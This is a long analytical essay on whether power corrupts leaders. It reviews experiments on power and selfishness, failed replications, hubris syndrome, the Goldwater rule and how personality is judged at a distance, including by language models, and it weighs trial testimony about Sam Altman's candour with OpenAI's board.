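Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), gave students at a Swiss business school real control over one another's earnings. In the first of two experiments, they randomly appointed 162 of 478 students as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous choice about how to divide points, which the researchers later exchanged for money. A leader with one follower chose from these options, which the instructions described in neutral terms:

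| Option | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 410 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 400 |
| Very selfish (offered to some leaders) | 370 | 10 | 380 |

The researchers varied power by giving leaders either one follower or three, and either the first three options or all four. A selfish choice brought the leader the same gain and the followers the same total loss in both group sizes, so each of three followers lost a third as much as a single follower would.

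Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent predicted chance of making a selfish or very selfish choice. The chance was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with a fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked students what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent chose the default, 16 percent the generous option and 3 percent the selfish one. Everyone heard these results before playing. The 168 leaders then each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. They all started with one follower and three options. The researchers gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers in the second stage and added a very selfish option in the third. The other 96 leaders had one follower and the same three options throughout.

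For leaders who gained power, the predicted chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 percent. For the others, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Among these, 81 percent of those who gained power broke their own standard at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of those who had little power. The difference is plausibly between 14 and 41 percentage points.

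The leaders had completed an honesty questionnaire several weeks earlier. Those who scored higher made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty slowed the increase in selfish choices as power grew. Only 72 leaders gained power, so the researchers could have missed a moderate protective effect. Power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone (one standard deviation above average) as on those with low testosterone (one below), though this result comes from a single sample of students.

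Bendahan and colleagues explain the effect of power with a formula for how much a leader benefits from taking an amount *x*:

benefit = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0).

Here *L* is what the leader starts with, *l* is the gain from each unit taken, and *n* is the most that other people consider fair to take. Each unit beyond *n* carries a psychological penalty, *c*(*p*), which falls as the leader's power *p* rises. A leader will take more than *n* only if *l* is greater than *c*(*p*).

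But the same results could occur even if power left people's consciences unchanged. Suppose a leader will break the rule only for a gain of more than 100 points. That leader will refuse a selfish option worth 50 extra points but accept one worth 150. Consistent with this, most of the increase in the second experiment came in the third stage, when the larger prize became available. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that having more followers may also make selfishness easier because each person loses less.

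*Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) provides some evidence against this simpler explanation. In its experiments, power made people more self-interested even outside the setting in which they held it, when the larger prize would not have been available. It also found suggestive evidence that power over others has this effect partly by weakening principled moral reasoning.

### What has replicated

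In many experiments on power, researchers ask some participants to write about a time they had power over another person, and others to write about a time someone had power over them. This method, called power priming, doesn't give participants control over anything. Researchers assume that the memory puts participants in a powerful or powerless frame of mind, but participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly.

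Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, tested about 1,630 people online to see how often participants guess a power study's hypothesis. They primed some participants and gave others a little real power by letting them divide five lottery tickets among five strangers, while a comparison group only watched. They also asked half the participants how powerful they felt, a common check that priming has worked. Participants later tried to pick the study's hypothesis from a list. Of those who had neither the priming nor the question, 7 percent got it right, compared with 46 percent of those who had both.

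The hypothesis was that power makes people take more risks. Participants with power described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, but they behaved no differently when money was at stake. In one task, they pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning a point for each pump and losing that balloon's points if it burst. The comparison group averaged 18.6 pumps and people with power averaged 0.27 more, a difference well within the range of chance. In the other task, they chose between a coin toss for $7 and a guaranteed sum. The guaranteed sum at which they stopped choosing the coin toss differed by about one cent between the two groups.

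These results are a good reason to distrust what primed people say they would do. They are weaker evidence about real power, because each ticket was worth only about ten cents on average. Khademi and colleagues also couldn't show that the effect on self-described risk-taking was larger where more people guessed the hypothesis.

Another weakness is that many experiments lack a neutral comparison group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues reviewed 399 studies in *Low power individuals in social power research* (2018) and found that 64 percent compared powerful people only with powerless ones. A difference between the two could arise because powerlessness makes people timid, even if power changes nothing. Yet researchers attributed the effect to high power in more than half of these studies. The argument about technology leaders requires comparing a powerful person with the same person in an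 ordinary position.

Recent reviews of the whole literature are more favourable. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, pooled 813 samples with 269,534 participants and concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was more strongly associated with boldness than powerlessness was with caution, which partly answers Schaerer's concern. Power seemed to affect behaviour more through people's feelings than through their thoughts.

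*Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* (Galinsky, Turek and colleagues, 2024) examined 270 statistically significant results from power experiments. Most of the p-values were well below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, as expected if the effects were real. If researchers had run many tests and published only those that reached significance by chance, many p-values would be just below 0.05. But participants who guess the hypothesis and play along would also produce very low p-values, because their behaviour does differ between conditions, and pooling many studies doesn't remove this bias.

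Attempts to repeat experiments have often failed. In a well-known experiment from 2006, people primed with power were worse at taking another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (2016) retested ten known effects, including this one, with 2,696 people from 20 university participant pools and 737 online. It found no evidence for the effect, according to *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) tested the effect again in person and online and found no clear effect overall. A 2025 replication of research on empathic concern, described in FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, found no significant difference between the powerful and powerless conditions among 265 people.

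Priming research in general has similar problems. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues found 70 close replications of social priming experiments, not limited to power. Only 17 percent had a significant result in the original direction. Lammers et al. defend the method by arguing that its effects depend on how easily people can recall a suitable memory, which may vary between groups. They found this pattern for confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour. This is a plausible explanation for some failed replications, but it also means that the results of priming studies partly reflect memory.

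An effect can also shrink when the same team repeats its work. *When those who know do share* tested whether power makes people withhold useful information from their group. The correlation fell from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third.

Some of the background evidence that power corrupts has weakened too. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Piff and others in which people of higher social class behaved less ethically. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two preregistered replications of the 2012 field studies, and neither found this effect.

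Experiments that give people real power over money deserve more weight than priming studies. They support the modest claim that people with more power over others tend to take more for themselves when nobody can stop them. The evidence that power makes people less able to understand or care about others is much weaker.

### Corrupting or revealing

Many researchers think power mostly reveals what people are already like. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine and says it enhances "what would normally be there". His team's review linked power to aggression and sexual harassment, but also to helping others and speaking up.

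If power reveals character, selfish people should become more selfish when they gain it, while considerate people should change little or become more considerate. If power corrupts, most people should behave worse once they have it, including those who started out honest.

Several studies fit the first pattern. Bendahan and colleagues cite DeCelles and others (2012), who found that power made people more prone to act selfishly if being moral mattered little to their self-image. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) found something similar for people who treat relationships as exchanges of favours. Lamprinakos describes experiments in which power could increase or decrease cheating, depending on what people had been thinking beforehand.

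The evidence about dark traits is less consistent. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* reports that power causes overconfidence particularly in narcissistic people. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, power had no overall effect on how much people overestimated their understanding of how things work. Powerful narcissists overestimated theirs most, but this result was significant in only one of two tests. *Low Power and High Psychopathy* (2025) links psychological aggression to psychopathy combined with a lack of power, the opposite of what we would expect if power brought out the worst behaviour in callous people.

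Sturm and Antonakis (2015) suggest in *Interpersonal Power* that both accounts could be partly right, since power can profoundly change people and also free them to express themselves. Bendahan's experiment supports both. Honest leaders became more selfish too, which looks like corruption, but power affected leaders with high testosterone more, so it also magnified an existing difference. Mead et al. (2018) connect the two accounts by proposing that power makes people more narcissistic, especially more entitled, and most strongly in people with high testosterone.

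Whether power only reveals character or also corrupts it, good behaviour before someone gains power is weak evidence of how they will behave afterwards. A chief executive who needs the board, the staff and the customers has reasons to treat them well, and may treat them differently once that need is gone. A good enough personality test could still identify the dangerous people in advance if power only reveals character, but even a perfect test would miss some of them if power also corrupts.

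### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that high office can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They studied biographies and other accounts of American presidents and British prime ministers from the previous century, and listed 14 symptoms. Many overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, but Owen and Davidson considered five unique to hubris syndrome, including identifying oneself with the nation and being certain that history will vindicate one's decisions. To qualify, a leader needed at least three symptoms, including one of those five. They thought that George W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair met these criteria.

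Owen and Davidson argue that hubris syndrome develops after years of great power and success with few constraints, and usually fades when the person leaves office. If so, it would differ from ordinary narcissism, which starts early in life and lasts, and no test taken before office could detect it.

Hubris syndrome is a clinical hypothesis, not an established diagnosis. Nobody tested these leaders' personalities before, during and after their time in office, so we can't tell whether they changed or whether power let them show traits they had always had. Owen and Davidson also knew how each career had turned out. After a failed war, a biographer may describe as hubris the same behaviour they would have called resolve if the war had succeeded. In a stronger study, several raters would score speeches and private letters from different years without knowing who wrote them or when. The study would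 also include politicians who never reached the highest office.

### From a few dollars to a company or a state

In Bendahan's second experiment, one very selfish choice earned the leader an extra $3 and cost each of three followers $1.20. Leaders took home $59 on average. They were students with an average age of 21, they held power for 15 decisions, and nobody could identify or punish them.

The head of a large company can hold power for decades, over thousands of employees and sometimes millions of customers. That gives them time to get used to deference and feel entitled to it, which could make the effects of power much larger than in a laboratory. But the head of a company also has a reputation to lose and usually needs other people to carry out orders. Someone trying to take over a state could lose their fortune, their freedom or their life. Bendahan and colleagues point out that most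 leaders consider their chances of getting caught, and suggest that future experiments include a risk of heavy losses. No ethical experiment could make those losses, or the prize, nearly as large as in a power grab.

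## Judging a leader's personality without meeting them

Few leaders of large companies or governments will take a personality test for a researcher, so researchers usually have to judge a leader's personality from speeches, interviews, biographies and the accounts of people who know the leader. Psychologists call this assessment at a distance. The best-known restriction on it is the Goldwater rule, which bars members of the American Psychiatric Association from giving professional opinions on public figures without examining them and getting their consent.

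### The poll that led to the rule

In 1964, Ralph Ginzburg, publisher of the magazine *Fact*, and his editor Warren Boroson wanted to warn voters against Senator Barry Goldwater, the Republican nominee for president. They wrote to 12,356 psychiatrists to ask whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied (about one in five), 1,189 said no, 657 said yes and 571 said they did not know enough about him. The magazine reported on its cover that 1,189 psychiatrists considered Goldwater unfit, fewer than one in ten of those asked. According to Time, the psychiatrists' comments included "grossly psychotic", "mass murderer" and "chronic schizophrenic".

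The Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (1969) describes how Ginzburg and Boroson worked. Before doing any research, Boroson wrote to a Goldwater opponent that the article would blame the senator's temper on "deep-seated doubts about his masculinity". The letter to psychiatrists asked whether Goldwater seemed callous and prone to destructiveness, and mentioned two "nervous breakdowns". Goldwater and his doctor denied that he had ever had one in the medical sense. The replies included 1,749 that were unsigned. Ginzburg edited every reply he published, cutting remarks in Goldwater's favour and adding sentences of his own.

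Goldwater sued for libel. Because he had been running for high office, he had to prove that Ginzburg knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. But the judges also wrote that voters need to know about the mental stability of anyone who might control nuclear weapons, and called this knowledge "not only relevant but indeed crucial".

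### Whom the rule binds and what it forbids

The American Psychiatric Association adopted Section 7.3 of its ethical principles in 1973. Under it, psychiatrists may discuss psychiatric issues in general but may not give a professional opinion about a person in the public eye unless they have examined that person and have proper authorization to speak.

In March 2017, two months after Donald Trump took office, the American Psychiatric Association's Ethics Committee reaffirmed the Goldwater Rule and explained that it covers more than diagnoses. Under this reading, psychiatrists also break the rule if they use their professional expertise to comment on a public figure's mood, behaviour or speech, or to offer reassurance, such as saying that someone does not have a mental disorder (American Psychiatric Association, *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*, 2017).

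The rule was still in force in 2026 and binds only the association's own members, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* notes that other organisations and professions may set their own standards. Psychologists had no comparable rule in 2017. The American Psychological Association has since been drafting a new ethics code, and the public comment period ended in March 2025, according to IAAP's *Ethics*.

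The American Psychiatric Association's *Opinions of the Ethics Committee on The Principles of Medical Ethics* (2025) states that the principles bind all members, but that the committee's opinions are not official positions of the association. The ban in Section 7.3 is therefore binding on members, while the broad reading of it from 2017 is only the committee's interpretation.

The committee also allows several things that popular accounts of the rule leave out. Psychiatrists may, as private citizens, criticise a leader. They may publish peer-reviewed profiles of historical figures, provided they make no diagnosis, and may assess someone for a court or an authorised agency without examining them. MDedge summarises the rule as applying only to statements that are professional, public and about an individual.

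The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater Rule bars member psychiatrists from telling a newspaper, as a professional opinion, that a CEO they haven't examined is a narcissist. It doesn't apply to management scholars, who are free to publish estimates of the same CEO's narcissism based on photographs and pay.

### Consent, accuracy and harm

The Ethics Committee defends the rule on three grounds. First, psychiatrists evaluate people with their consent or other authorization, such as a court order, and a psychiatrist commenting on a public figure has neither. Second, a proper evaluation includes a thorough history and an examination, so an opinion without them falls below the profession's standards. Third, public comments can stigmatise people with mental illness and make patients doubt their own psychiatrists.

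Critics of the rule accept that the poll was a disgrace. Lesaca (2026), in *The Goldwater Rule and the cost of psychiatric silence*, writes that psychiatry had "profoundly embarrassed itself". But *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* calls the rule an excessive response and points out that expert witnesses, insurers and biographers all make diagnoses without interviewing the person. The committee replies that courts authorise expert witnesses and limit the use of their opinions. This answers the objection about consent but not the one about accuracy, because a court's authorisation does not make an opinion more likely to be right.

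In *The Goldwater Rule* (2017; journal publication 2018), Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam make the most detailed case against the rule's scientific basis. They argue that unstructured interviews, in which the clinician decides what to ask, have questionable validity, and that clinicians have the same cognitive biases as other people. They also cite research showing that useful information can come from people who know the person and from records of what the person has done. In *The role of psychiatrists in the age of Trump* (2017), Lilienfeld writes that there is "negligible" evidence that a valid diagnosis requires a direct interview.

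This argument is especially relevant to dark traits, because a manipulative person may do well in an interview. Among the managers Babiak studied, those with high psychopathy scores got good ratings for communication and bad ones for teamwork, and an hour of conversation might have revealed only their communication skills.

Suicide researchers often have to diagnose people who have died, so they have tested whether they can do so without interviewing the person. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* checked its method on 30 living people. One set of interviewers questioned somebody who knew the person, and another set, who had not seen those results, questioned the person directly. For personality disorders, the two sets of diagnoses had a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only seven of the 30 people had such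 a disorder, so disagreement about two people would give a similar figure.

The result is good, but these researchers had much better evidence than a journalist or voter does. For *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide*, investigators interviewed each informant two or three times, usually for two to three hours, and checked the answers against medical files and, where possible, diaries. Lilienfeld and colleagues also have good sources in mind, including interviews with family and friends (Emory University, 2017). Their evidence weakens the claim that a psychiatrist must meet someone to assess them, but it doesn't show that a psychiatrist can assess someone from television clips.

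Lilienfeld and colleagues also argue that psychologists with suitable expertise may sometimes have a "duty to inform" the public about a leader's mental health, with appropriate caveats. Some psychiatrists argue similarly from the Tarasoff doctrine, under which therapists must protect people whom a patient threatens. The Ethics Committee answers that the doctrine applies only to people the psychiatrist is treating or evaluating. That is a fair answer about professional law, but a psychiatrist could still have a moral duty to warn the public about someone who is not a patient.

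Whether an expert has a duty to speak publicly about a leader's personality depends on how much the expert knows that the public doesn't. Silence could do real harm if a psychologist has private accounts from the leader's former colleagues. But if the psychologist has only seen the same interviews as everyone else, a professional title may give the opinion more weight than the evidence deserves.

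### How well acquaintances and strangers judge

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled 263 samples in which people rated the personalities of 44,178 others. To test accuracy, they examined whether raters agreed with one another and with the person's own description, and whether their ratings predicted behaviour. Other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. This supports Lilienfeld and colleagues' case for using informants.

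Seeing someone often made raters somewhat more accurate, but large improvements required a close relationship. This limits how accurately the public can judge a public figure, because almost none of the millions of people who often see that person know them well. It also suggests that a director who has sat through a hundred board meetings with a CEO may judge the CEO's personality less accurately than a close friend would.

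Closeness helped raters most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and very little with traits on which one end of the scale is plainly better, such as agreeableness. Friends may be reluctant to call someone cold or cruel, and enemies may be too willing to. Callousness, the trait that matters most for predicting a power grab, is close to the low end of agreeableness, so even close acquaintances have a limited advantage in judging it.

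### Rating the presidents

Historians and biographers know a great deal about presidents they have never met. Watts and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, used experts' general personality ratings of the 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush, as they were before taking office. The researchers calculated narcissism scores from these ratings. Lyndon Johnson scored highest on grandiose narcissism, followed by Theodore Roosevelt. Lilienfeld and Miller, two critics of the Goldwater rule, were among the researchers.

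Presidents scored higher on grandiose narcissism than the general population, and later presidents tended to score higher than earlier ones. Those with higher scores did better in historians' rankings of overall greatness, were more persuasive in public and initiated more legislation. They were also more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress and to behave unethically. Vulnerable narcissism was not linked to greatness.

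Impeachment and unethical conduct in office are closer to a power grab than accounting fraud is, because they involve the power of the state. But a president's opponents decide whether to propose impeachment, and an assertive president gives them more reasons to. With only 42 presidents, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker relationships or overestimated the ones it found.

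The experts also knew how each presidency had turned out, which may have influenced their personality ratings. Asking them to describe the man as he was before he took office reduces this problem, but a biographer describing the young senator still knows how he did as president. If historians remember a president as bold, that reputation alone may raise his scores for both narcissism and greatness. The results for legislation are less vulnerable because bills can be counted.

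### Politics and reputation

Raters' politics are a more obvious source of error when the leader is still in office. Hyatt and colleagues (2018), in *Dr. Jekyll or Mr. Hyde?*, collected descriptions of Donald Trump's personality from people who had voted for him and people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. The two groups described his personality very differently.

Professional training does not necessarily stop political views from affecting such judgements. Ginzburg and Boroson's letter cited a survey in which psychiatrists preferred Goldwater's opponent, Lyndon Johnson, by ten to one, while about two-thirds of doctors in general preferred Goldwater. The Second Circuit noted that the letter left out other findings from the same survey, which showed that psychiatrists had favoured Johnson even more strongly over other leading Republicans and that in 1960 they had been the only medical specialty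 to prefer Kennedy to Nixon. Many of the 1,189 psychiatrists who called Goldwater unfit may therefore have been expressing dislike of Republicans rather than a judgement about his mind.

Researchers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of accuracy, but raters can agree because they have all seen the same coverage. Suppose each rater's score for a leader is the sum of three parts: the leader's true level of a trait, an error in the leader's public image that affects every rater equally, and the rater's own random error. Let the true level and each rater's own error both vary among leaders with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. The results then depend on how much the error in the public image varies:

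| Variance of the error in the public image | Correlation between two raters | Correlation between the average of ten raters and the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

As the misleading image becomes more influential, raters agree more with each other but become less accurate. Adding raters doesn't fix this, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. If the image has three times the variance of the true trait, the average of even a million ratings would correlate at only 0.50 with that trait.

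To reduce this problem, researchers need raters with separate sources of information, such as a sibling, a former deputy and a business rival who have not discussed the leader with one another. Each will be biased, but probably not in the same direction. Ginzburg instead sent every psychiatrist the same story about nervous breakdowns.

### Speech, text and language models

Computers can score thousands of leaders by the same procedure, which makes it less likely that a disliked politician will be judged differently. *Measuring CEO personality* (Harrison and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that estimates CEOs' Big Five traits from their language. The researchers trained it on ratings by people who had watched CEOs on video. They used it to study the heads of large American companies and found that CEOs' traits were related to how much their companies changed strategy.

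This kind of program predicts how observers would rate the CEO. If observers mistake confidence for competence or bluntness for cruelty, the program will learn the same mistakes, and testing it against more ratings by similar observers won't reveal them.

Large language models can estimate personality without training on ratings. In the 2023 research on Facebook posts, estimates by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated 0.29 on average with users' questionnaire scores. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright and colleagues had newer models score people from short accounts of their thoughts and daily lives. The models agreed with people's self-descriptions about as well as friends and relatives usually do. But these participants were volunteers talking about themselves, with little reason to mislead anyone.

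Even a real correlation leaves wide uncertainty about one person. Suppose the correlation between posts and questionnaire scores is 0.29, both measures follow bell curves, and an executive's posts score two standard deviations above average on some trait. The best estimate of the executive's questionnaire score is then only about 0.6 standard deviations above average, with a 95 percent range from 1.3 below average to 2.5 above. The executive could well be ordinary or even below average on that trait.

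Executives' words are also less revealing than most people's. Communications staff write many of their speeches and posts, and lawyers may check them. A program that scores personality from a shareholder letter may therefore be measuring the staff writer's personality, or the conventions of such letters. Researchers often prefer the question-and-answer part of calls with investors because executives can't read their answers from a script, but executives still rehearse for likely questions. Chief executives can also sound cautious on these calls, whatever they are like in private, because securities law punishes careless statements.

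When a language model rates a speech by a famous chief executive, the rating may reflect the executive's reputation instead of the words, because the model has probably learned from thousands of articles about that person. Deleting the name may not be enough, since the products and events in the text can identify the speaker. In that case, agreement between several models would be weak evidence that the rating is right, because they may all have learned from the same coverage. Researchers could test for this by rewriting the passage as if an unknown executive had spoken it and checking whether the score changes.

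### Hitler and Aristide

Intelligence agencies profile foreign leaders because governments have to make decisions about people who will never agree to an examination. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a secret profile of Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. His team read what others had written about Hitler and interviewed people who had known him. Langer considered several ways Hitler's career might end, including assassination, death in battle and a military revolt, and judged suicide the most likely. He also expected Hitler to appear in public less often as defeats mounted. Hitler had largely withdrawn from public view by the time he killed himself in April 1945.

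The profile was useful as a forecast, though it is hard to show that it improved any Allied decision. It also contained psychoanalytic speculation and lurid claims about Hitler's sexuality that rested on poor evidence. Langer called Hitler a neurotic psychopath on the border of schizophrenia, but he predicted suicide partly because Hitler had often threatened it. Someone who knew about those threats could have made the same prediction without any diagnosis. One correct forecast is also weak support for a theory, particularly when a defeated dictator had few other options.

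The Central Intelligence Agency's profile of Jean-Bertrand Aristide shows the risk of relying on unchecked facts. Soldiers overthrew Aristide, the elected president of Haiti, in 1991. In 1993, while the Clinton administration was trying to restore him to office, the agency told members of Congress that he was mentally unstable and had received psychiatric treatment at a hospital in Montreal. Opponents of his return used the profile to argue that he was unfit to govern. Reporters from the *Miami Herald* then checked with the hospital, which had no record of him as a patient.

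American troops returned Aristide to Haiti in 1994, and he handed power to an elected successor in 1996. His later presidency brought serious accusations of political violence, so some doubts about him were reasonable. But the claim that seemed most like hard medical evidence was discredited, and secrecy had made it harder for anyone, including Aristide, to challenge it.

Both profiles were authorised, and the American Psychiatric Association distinguishes such work from public comments that psychiatrists make on their own initiative. The Haitian case shows that an authorised profile can still be inaccurate, and that it may not stay confidential once it becomes useful in a political dispute.

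### What a careful assessor can say

An assessor who has never met a leader can still describe what the leader has done. Suppose board minutes and two former directors independently show that a chief executive gave the board false information three times in one year. The assessor can report this as evidence that the executive is willing to mislead the people supervising them. Calling the executive a psychopath would add claims about remorse, empathy and the rest of the executive's life that the minutes do not support. The label would also do little to help directors decide how closely to supervise the executive, since the false statements are already a reason for concern.

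The assessor should look just as hard for contrary evidence, such as occasions when the executive volunteered bad news. Boroson marked derogatory passages about Goldwater for Ginzburg's attention and skipped compliments in the same paragraphs. Collecting evidence this way could make almost any leader look dangerous. The assessor should also consider whether a mistake, bad advice from staff or pressure from investors could explain the false statements.

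For scholarly profiles, the Ethics Committee requires authors to identify their methods, materials and the limits of their evidence, including the lack of an examination. This is a sensible standard for people outside psychiatry too. Readers also need to know how sure the assessor is and what would change that judgment. In the invented case, an assessor could defensibly conclude that the executive is probably more willing than most to deceive a board. The assessor might have only moderate confidence in this because both former directors left after a dispute, and might add that emails from the time could settle whether the executive knew the information was false.

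## Testimony, documents and statements about frontier AI leaders

Former colleagues have accused some leaders of frontier AI developers of lying, avoiding oversight or wanting too much control. Most of the public evidence concerns Sam Altman and Elon Musk, because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024 and the lawsuit made years of emails, messages and diary entries public. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The evidence helps establish what these leaders did, but nobody could responsibly use it to diagnose them.

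### Which sources deserve the most weight

Sworn testimony generally deserves the most weight, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers can question the witness. Documents from the time come next, because someone who wrote an email in 2017 could not know how events would turn out. But lawyers choose which emails a court sees, and people often write emails to win an argument. On-record statements, such as interviews and company announcements, come third, because a named author risks embarrassment if the statement proves false. Anonymous accounts come last, because readers can't tell whether the source saw the events or has a grudge.

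A witness's firsthand knowledge of events can matter more than an oath. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's board, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Sam Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, he had heard this from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who was relating a conversation with another executive, and he had not checked it with that executive. Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham has publicly denied that it fired Altman.

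News reports of testimony can also be wrong. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says Murati testified that Musk was "creating chaos" among executives, while Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) says she used those words about Altman. The second version is probably right, because Murati had complained to Altman about chaos in a 2022 memo.

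### The board's decision and the law firm's review

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, it announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. The phrase is milder than an accusation of lying, because a person can fail to be candid by leaving things out.

After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's 2024 summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the November statement accurately gave the board's reasons, and that the board had the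 authority to dismiss him. But it also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the board had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

This does not clear Altman of misleading the board, because directors can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The summary does not list the disputed statements and contains no finding on whether they were true. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial that Altman had made a new board a condition of his return and wanted one that "would work with me". A review commissioned by that new board therefore calls for some caution, though Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors in charge of it.

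Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then left the board, responded to the review with a joint statement. They had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

### What Altman's colleagues testified

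In his 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, and testified that he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". He thought the board should dismiss Altman, and had been considering this for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he also spent about a year gathering evidence. In the deposition, however, he said only that he had been considering the dismissal for that long, and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them.

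Most or all of those screenshots came from Murati. The memo named several people who could confirm particular incidents, but Sutskever had not spoken to them, which he said had not occurred to him, and he knew of no director who had. One incident concerned whether the new GPT-4 Turbo model needed approval from an internal safety board. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the board or what Altman had wanted. He had not changed his mind about Altman, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did have firsthand knowledge of another incident, in which he said Altman told him and a fellow researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

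Murati's testimony is therefore more important than the memo. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that Altman once told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She also testified that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. According to The Standard, when a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always". She had criticised his management in a 2022 memo, long before the dismissal, though her complaint there about "constant panic" concerned disorganisation, not dishonesty.

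Toner testified that the board had no single reason for its decision. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said the board had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had prepared to release ChatGPT without telling it.

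Altman rejected these descriptions, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Documents at the trial showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman testified that he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict.

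Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also raised Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he held no equity in OpenAI. Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he had not mentioned to the senators, and said he did not believe he had misled people in business. This is one of the easier accusations to check, because nobody disputes the statement or the holding. It is unclear whether he meant to mislead the senators or thought the interest too minor to mention.

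### How far to trust the witnesses

Most of the witnesses had something to gain or lose:

| Witness | Possible reason to be hard on Altman | Possible reason to be easy on him |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Runs a competing company and helped dismiss him | Owns about $7 billion of OpenAI, which he thinks probably pays his legal fees |
| Murati | Runs a competing company | None apparent |
| Toner and McCauley | Voted to dismiss him and left the board when he returned | None apparent |
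| Zilis | Works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with Musk | None apparent |
| Achiam | None apparent | Works for OpenAI |
| Taylor | None apparent | Chairs the board that kept him in office |

Sutskever's testimony is more credible because he still holds OpenAI shares, and damaging the company could cost him a fortune. Murati's criticism of Altman's honesty is also more credible because she said she had wanted him to stay. She had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully, and feared that the company would fall apart.

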